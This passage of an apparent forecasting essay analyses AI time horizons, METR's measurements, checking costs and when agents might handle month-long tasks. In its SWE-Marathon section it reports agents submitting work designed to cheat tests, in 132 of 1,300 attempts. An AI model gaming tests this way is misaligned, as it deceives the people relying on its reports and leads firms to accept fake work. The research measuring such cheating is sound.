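The most direct test of selection would be to have experts grade the outputs of several years of models on the same hard-to-check tasks, without knowing which model produced which output. Professionals would also do the tasks, to provide human times and success rates. If horizons on this work grew as fast as those for software, benchmarks would have missed progress. The graders would not need great precision to see a difference, because if horizons double every four months on one kind of work and every eight months on another, the ratio between them grows eightfold in two years.

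That test would not separate the effect of training from that of data. To do so, a developer could build a reliable scoring program for part of a kind of work that nobody can currently score automatically. One copy of a model would practise against the program, while another would get the same amount of extra computing and more examples of good human work. If the first copy improved much more on new tasks, and experts agreed that its work was better, the scoring would explain the difference. AI companies probably have such results from their own training, but they have little commercial reason to publish them.

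Almost all time horizons measured so far are for checkable work because of how tasks are selected for measurement. Reinforcement learning is currently the most plausible reason those horizons have grown so quickly. It is still unknown whether progress on other work is slower, and if so, by how much.

### Using horizons for different kinds of work

The kinds of work with the longest horizons also tend to take the least effort to check, so a long horizon may be a fair guide to how useful a model is for that work. The Bun port, for example, had a checking ratio below 0.05. With a ratio of 0.05 and a 40-hour horizon, Ord's half-life formula gives a break-even length of 173 hours, or about a month of work.

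This applies only if users can check answers as well as the researchers can. *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests, from problems that developers can score only because they already know the answers. Competition mathematics is in the second group. A developer can train and test a model on thousands of solved problems, but someone who asks it a new one has no answer key and must follow the reasoning. A model can therefore have a long time horizon on problems whose answers take its users a lot of work to check.

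Using a software horizon for hard-to-check work overstates the model's chance of success and understates the cost of checking. Suppose the bicycle maker's manager assumes a 40-hour horizon and a checking ratio of 0.05 for market analysis, but the true values are four hours and 0.5. Correcting only the horizon lowers the break-even length from 173 hours to 17, and correcting only the checking ratio lowers it to 40. Correcting both lowers it to four hours, because the two errors multiply.

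Nobody has measured either number for market analysis, and a manager would find them hard to learn from experience. A programmer who gives an agent too long a task often finds out the same day, when the tests fail. The bicycle maker may not find out until the Polish sales figures arrive, and by then the manager could have used the same agent for a dozen other reports.

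## Extrapolating to month-long tasks

The simplest forecast starts from a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. A month of work, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours, is 4.2 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 2.06 times to reach it. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Faisal reports, that would take 7.4 months, until around the start of July 2027.

Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts given a month for a task would also outperform people at building large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. A month is also about when new employees start to produce value for their employer, so an AI that could handle a month-long task might be able to learn how a firm works, as a new hire does.

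### Forecasts and their revisions

The table shows how the date depends on the doubling time, always starting from 40 hours on 20 November 2026.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | February 2028 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | August 2027 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 reports | July 2027 |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | May 2027 |

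In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for when AI would reach a one-month time horizon was mid-2029. Their range began in mid-2028, and the paper gives its end as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another. They wrote that if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date would probably fall in 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in the faster trend because it depended on only seven models, but so far it has been more accurate. Even if horizons now went back to doubling every seven months, they would reach a month more than a year before the central estimate.

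On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave about an 80 percent chance that it would be under 40. In early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. At the current pace, November's 40-hour horizon would grow to about 52 hours by the end of December, roughly twice the January forecast and half the March one. But horizon levels could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which gives a range of 23 to 119 hours, so the November result is too uncertain to tell which forecast was closer.

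The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts advanced AI, uses METR's data to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's January revision.

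In its January note on misreadings, METR warns that the group's model is very sensitive to how much faster each successive doubling is. Changing this assumption can move the forecast for the Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. It matters little for a month-long horizon, which is much closer. The horizon reaches a month of work, or 167 hours, in 7.0 months if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and in 7.8 months if each takes 10 percent more. For a year of work, about 2,000 hours, the same two assumptions give 16 and 26 months.

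### Adding reliability and checking

Suppose a user's requirements divide the usable task length by *k*. With a horizon of *h* and a doubling time of *d*, the wait for tasks of length *T* is

$$d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{h}\right) + d\,\log_2 k$$

If the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, *k* is 5, and reaching 80 percent success takes another 2.3 doublings, or 8.4 months. AI would then complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time by about March 2028. For work that needs a 98 percent success rate, *k* is 34 with a constant hazard, 92 with METR's curve and 362 with a falling hazard (κ = 0.6). AI would reach that rate on month-long tasks between January 2029 and January 2030, depending on *k*.

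The date also depends on how long checking takes. As before, delegation starts to save time when the success rate exceeds the checking ratio. If checking always takes a tenth as long as the work (*b* = 1), a month-long task takes 17 hours to check. Delegating it would break even at a horizon of 50 hours, which AI would reach in about five weeks, but nine in ten attempts would still fail. A manager might reasonably want to save half the month on average. That requires a 60 percent success rate and a horizon of 227 hours, which AI would reach in August 2027.

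A higher constant ratio only delays that date. At GDPval's checking ratio of 0.27, saving half the month requires a 77 percent success rate and a 443-hour horizon, which would arrive in December 2027. That is less than four months later, even though checking takes 2.7 times as long.

If *b* is 1.5, checking a month-long task takes longer than doing it, so the whole output never becomes worth delegating. The table shows how much later the dates get as *b* rises, again assuming a one-hour task takes six minutes to check.

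| Growth exponent | Delegation breaks even | Delegation saves half the month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2026 | August 2027 |
| 1.25 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 1.3 | June 2027 | October 2028 |
| 1.5 | Never | Never |

Saving half the month becomes impossible once *b* exceeds 1.31, and breaking even becomes impossible above 1.45. The code review evidence suggested that *b* is a little above 1, but with enough uncertainty that the true value could be on either side of these limits. Better measurements of the doubling time would not settle that. The limits apply when people check the month of work as one piece and to the same standard throughout. A manager who can divide the work at checkpoints can avoid them.

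### What counts as a month-long task

Cotra doubts that much month-long work is coherent in METR's sense, meaning hard to split into parts. Debugging one failing test is coherent, but in a month-long software project, one person can build the checkout while another builds the inventory screen. Cotra suspects that many projects lasting several months are bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks.

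If so, AI that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Taking "consistently" to mean an 80 percent success rate, this requires a 50 percent horizon of about 400 hours, which AI would reach in a year at the current pace. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

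Cotra also reports a colleague's proposal to measure a task by how long a large team would take to finish it. A failing test that takes one person an hour to fix would still count as about an hour. A month-long project that a team could finish in a week would count as a week, which would put it within reach of today's models. The proposal measures the difficulty of doing the work better than the effort of checking it, because somebody still has to confirm that the parts fit together.

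A software port, a research project and a business plan could each take one person a month, but they differ in how easily they can be split into parts and in what a reviewer can compare the results with.

A port is easy to divide into parts, and the old program provides correct outputs to check against. Cotra wrote in March that agents already seemed to have horizons of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, such as writing a browser or porting a large game. The Bun port also suggests this. For work like this, agents probably already have a month-long horizon, and the checking ratio can be very low.

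A research project is much harder to divide because each experiment depends on the results of earlier ones. A reviewer can repeat the final experiment on new data, which might take two days, or about a tenth of the working month. That would expose many false findings, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had missed a better question in the first week.

A business plan may be only 30 pages long, and different people can research the prices, the regulations and the competitors. A reviewer can check the figures in a few days, but the firm may not know for a year whether the plan's recommendation was right.

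METR's measurements don't show how much help an agent would get on a month-long task. In METR's example, a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace an employee who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. No METR task includes a conversation with a person, so the data fit both readings. Weekly feedback would also replace one check at the end of the month with four smaller ones.

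### Feedback that arrives months later

Waiting does not count towards V(*t*), so slow feedback does not increase it directly, but it does force the user to gather other evidence or accept a lower standard. Suppose the bicycle maker asks an agent for a month-long plan for entering the Polish market. The firm could test the plan by running a trial shop for three months. If two employees each spend ten hours a week on the trial, checking takes 260 hours, about one and a half times as long as writing the plan. If the firm skips the trial, it spends only a few days checking the figures, but it then acts on a plan verified to a lower standard.

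Slow feedback also makes the firm's experience with agents out of date, since its record may describe models it no longer uses. If it takes a year to learn whether a plan worked and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will by then have a horizon ten times as long as that of the model that wrote the plan.

### Why the measurements get weaker

METR had few long tasks before its November update, and most of their lengths were staff estimates. In its March analysis, METR compared such estimates with timed attempts on tasks that had both. About 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160.

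Such errors don't fully cancel out. The longest listed task times are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction cuts those horizons by about 30 percent, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. A 30 percent cut would delay the date when models reach a month-long horizon by nearly two months, and a 60 percent cut would delay it by almost five.

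There are so few long tasks that a handful can also change the estimated horizon. Leaving out METR's public tasks, only about 15 percent of the total, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from removing a few machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well.

Timing people on month-long tasks would be expensive. For the original study, METR collected over 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, only about half of the attempts succeeded. At that rate, getting three successful attempts at each of 30 month-long tasks would take 180 attempts and up to 30,000 hours, which would cost up to $4.5 million at $150 an hour. The work would also take months, and by then measuring the leading models might require even longer tasks.

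#### The November reanalysis

The reanalysis that ErnestScribbler published on 29 November shows that the horizon levels are less reliable than the doubling time and matter more for a forecast this close. A 10 percent change in the doubling time, a larger change than any variant produced, would shift the July 2027 date by about three weeks. The horizon levels could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the date by 4.3 months either way, to as early as February or as late as November 2027.

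The doubling time depends on ratios, so an error that affects all task lengths equally doesn't change it. If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's human testers were stronger on harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and has asked METR for the data. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks are right but its 40-hour tasks would take a typical professional 80 hours. The horizon would then have doubled every 3.2 months between March 2025 and November 2026, instead of every 3.8. If the 40-hour tasks really take 20 hours, it would have doubled every 4.6 months.

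METR argues that errors like this hardly affect its long-run trend, because its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. This argument is persuasive for growth since 2019 but less so for the last two years, the period the short doubling times come from. The statistical reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also found that four reasonable models of growth fit METR's data equally well but make very different forecasts.

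### SWE-Marathon

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents directly on software projects of roughly this length. Its 20 tasks would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. In one, the agent has to port Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many computers, from Go to Rust and pass about 3,600 tests. Other tasks include building a C compiler, an online chat service and a spreadsheet program.

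The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with five attempts at each task. None succeeded in more than 30 percent of its 100 attempts. A 30 percent pass rate is consistent with a horizon of about a week. If a typical task takes 126 hours, the logarithmic midpoint of the range, a model with a 47-hour horizon would have a 30 percent pass rate under METR's formula.

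These scores are from models released before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. If horizons have kept doubling every 3.6 months, models released six months later should score about 54 percent. A much lower score for today's best models would be good evidence that METR's trend doesn't hold for month-long projects.

Time limits may have held the agents back. They had between two and ten hours for each task, and the researchers did not tell them the limit. In a sample of 526 failures, the agent submitted code that didn't work in 42 percent of cases, ran out of time in 31 percent and tried to cheat in 15 percent. All but two of the failures showed signs that the agent had not tested its work well enough.

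#### Scoring month-long software

SWE-Marathon also shows how hard it is to score long tasks automatically. Most tasks have tests that the agent can see and stricter hidden ones. For some products, an AI model also uses the finished program through its graphical interface to judge whether it works well for a user. Before accepting a task, the researchers had another agent look for ways to pass without doing the work.

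In 132 of the 1,300 attempts, the agent submitted something designed to cheat the tests. The scoring system caught all 132, though Desai and colleagues warn that their audit could have missed cheating that left no trace. The pass rate was 11.3 percent among attempts that used the least text for their task and 8.3 percent among those that used the most. If the overall pass rate was near 10 percent, the agent tried to cheat about as often as it genuinely passed. A firm with weaker tests might have accepted nearly one fake for each real success.

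### Opposing views of the trend

Some forecasters treat the horizon trend as the best available guide to very capable AI. Kwa and colleagues write that a system able to do month-long tasks could transform society even at 50 percent reliability. In November, Cotra argued that progress could soon be faster than the trend, because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If this speedup halved the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8, the horizon would reach one month in March 2027. But the faster progress ran from October 2025 to October 2026, so the 3.6-month figure probably already includes much of it.

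These forecasts assume that checking will not slow AI down for long. If an AI company could lay off all its engineers, no engineers would be needed to review code, so the Automated Coder must be trustworthy enough to work without them or able to check its own work. Cotra imagines researchers doing everything ten times as fast, including reading, which would also leave them little time to check.

Critics doubt that the trend describes usable work at all. In a discussion on the news site Transformer, a critic who wrote an essay against METR's chart objects that many of the human completion times are guesses, that the tasks are unrealistic, and that AI companies train their models intensively for such benchmarks. Other benchmarks show similar growth, but the critic argues that they add little support because they share the same faults. METR partly agrees, writing in its January note that developers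 can train on anything a program can score, so it is hard to design a scored task that doesn't overstate performance at real work.

Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google leads to a similar criticism. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks. The critics assume that people will have to judge much of the important work, and that passing a test will remain a poor substitute for their judgment. Their case is strongest for business plans and research projects, and weakest for software ports.

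#### AI that can check a month of work

An AI that can do a month's work might also be able to check such work. Checking is itself a task, with length V(*t*), so a model's horizon gives a rough estimate of how well it would check. Suppose a model has a 167-hour horizon. If *b* is 1, checking a month-long task takes about 17 hours, and Ord's half-life formula gives the model a 93 percent chance of doing that correctly. If *b* is 1.5, checking takes 216 hours, and the chance falls to 41 percent. An exponent that makes long work too time-consuming for people to check would therefore also make it harder for AI to check.

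The 93 percent figure is probably too optimistic, because models tend to share errors.

METR also measured its horizons on tasks with clear instructions, while part of checking is deciding whether the work is what the firm wanted. An AI checker could cut a person's checking time from 17 hours to the few needed for that decision, but only once the firm had evidence that the checker's approvals were correct.
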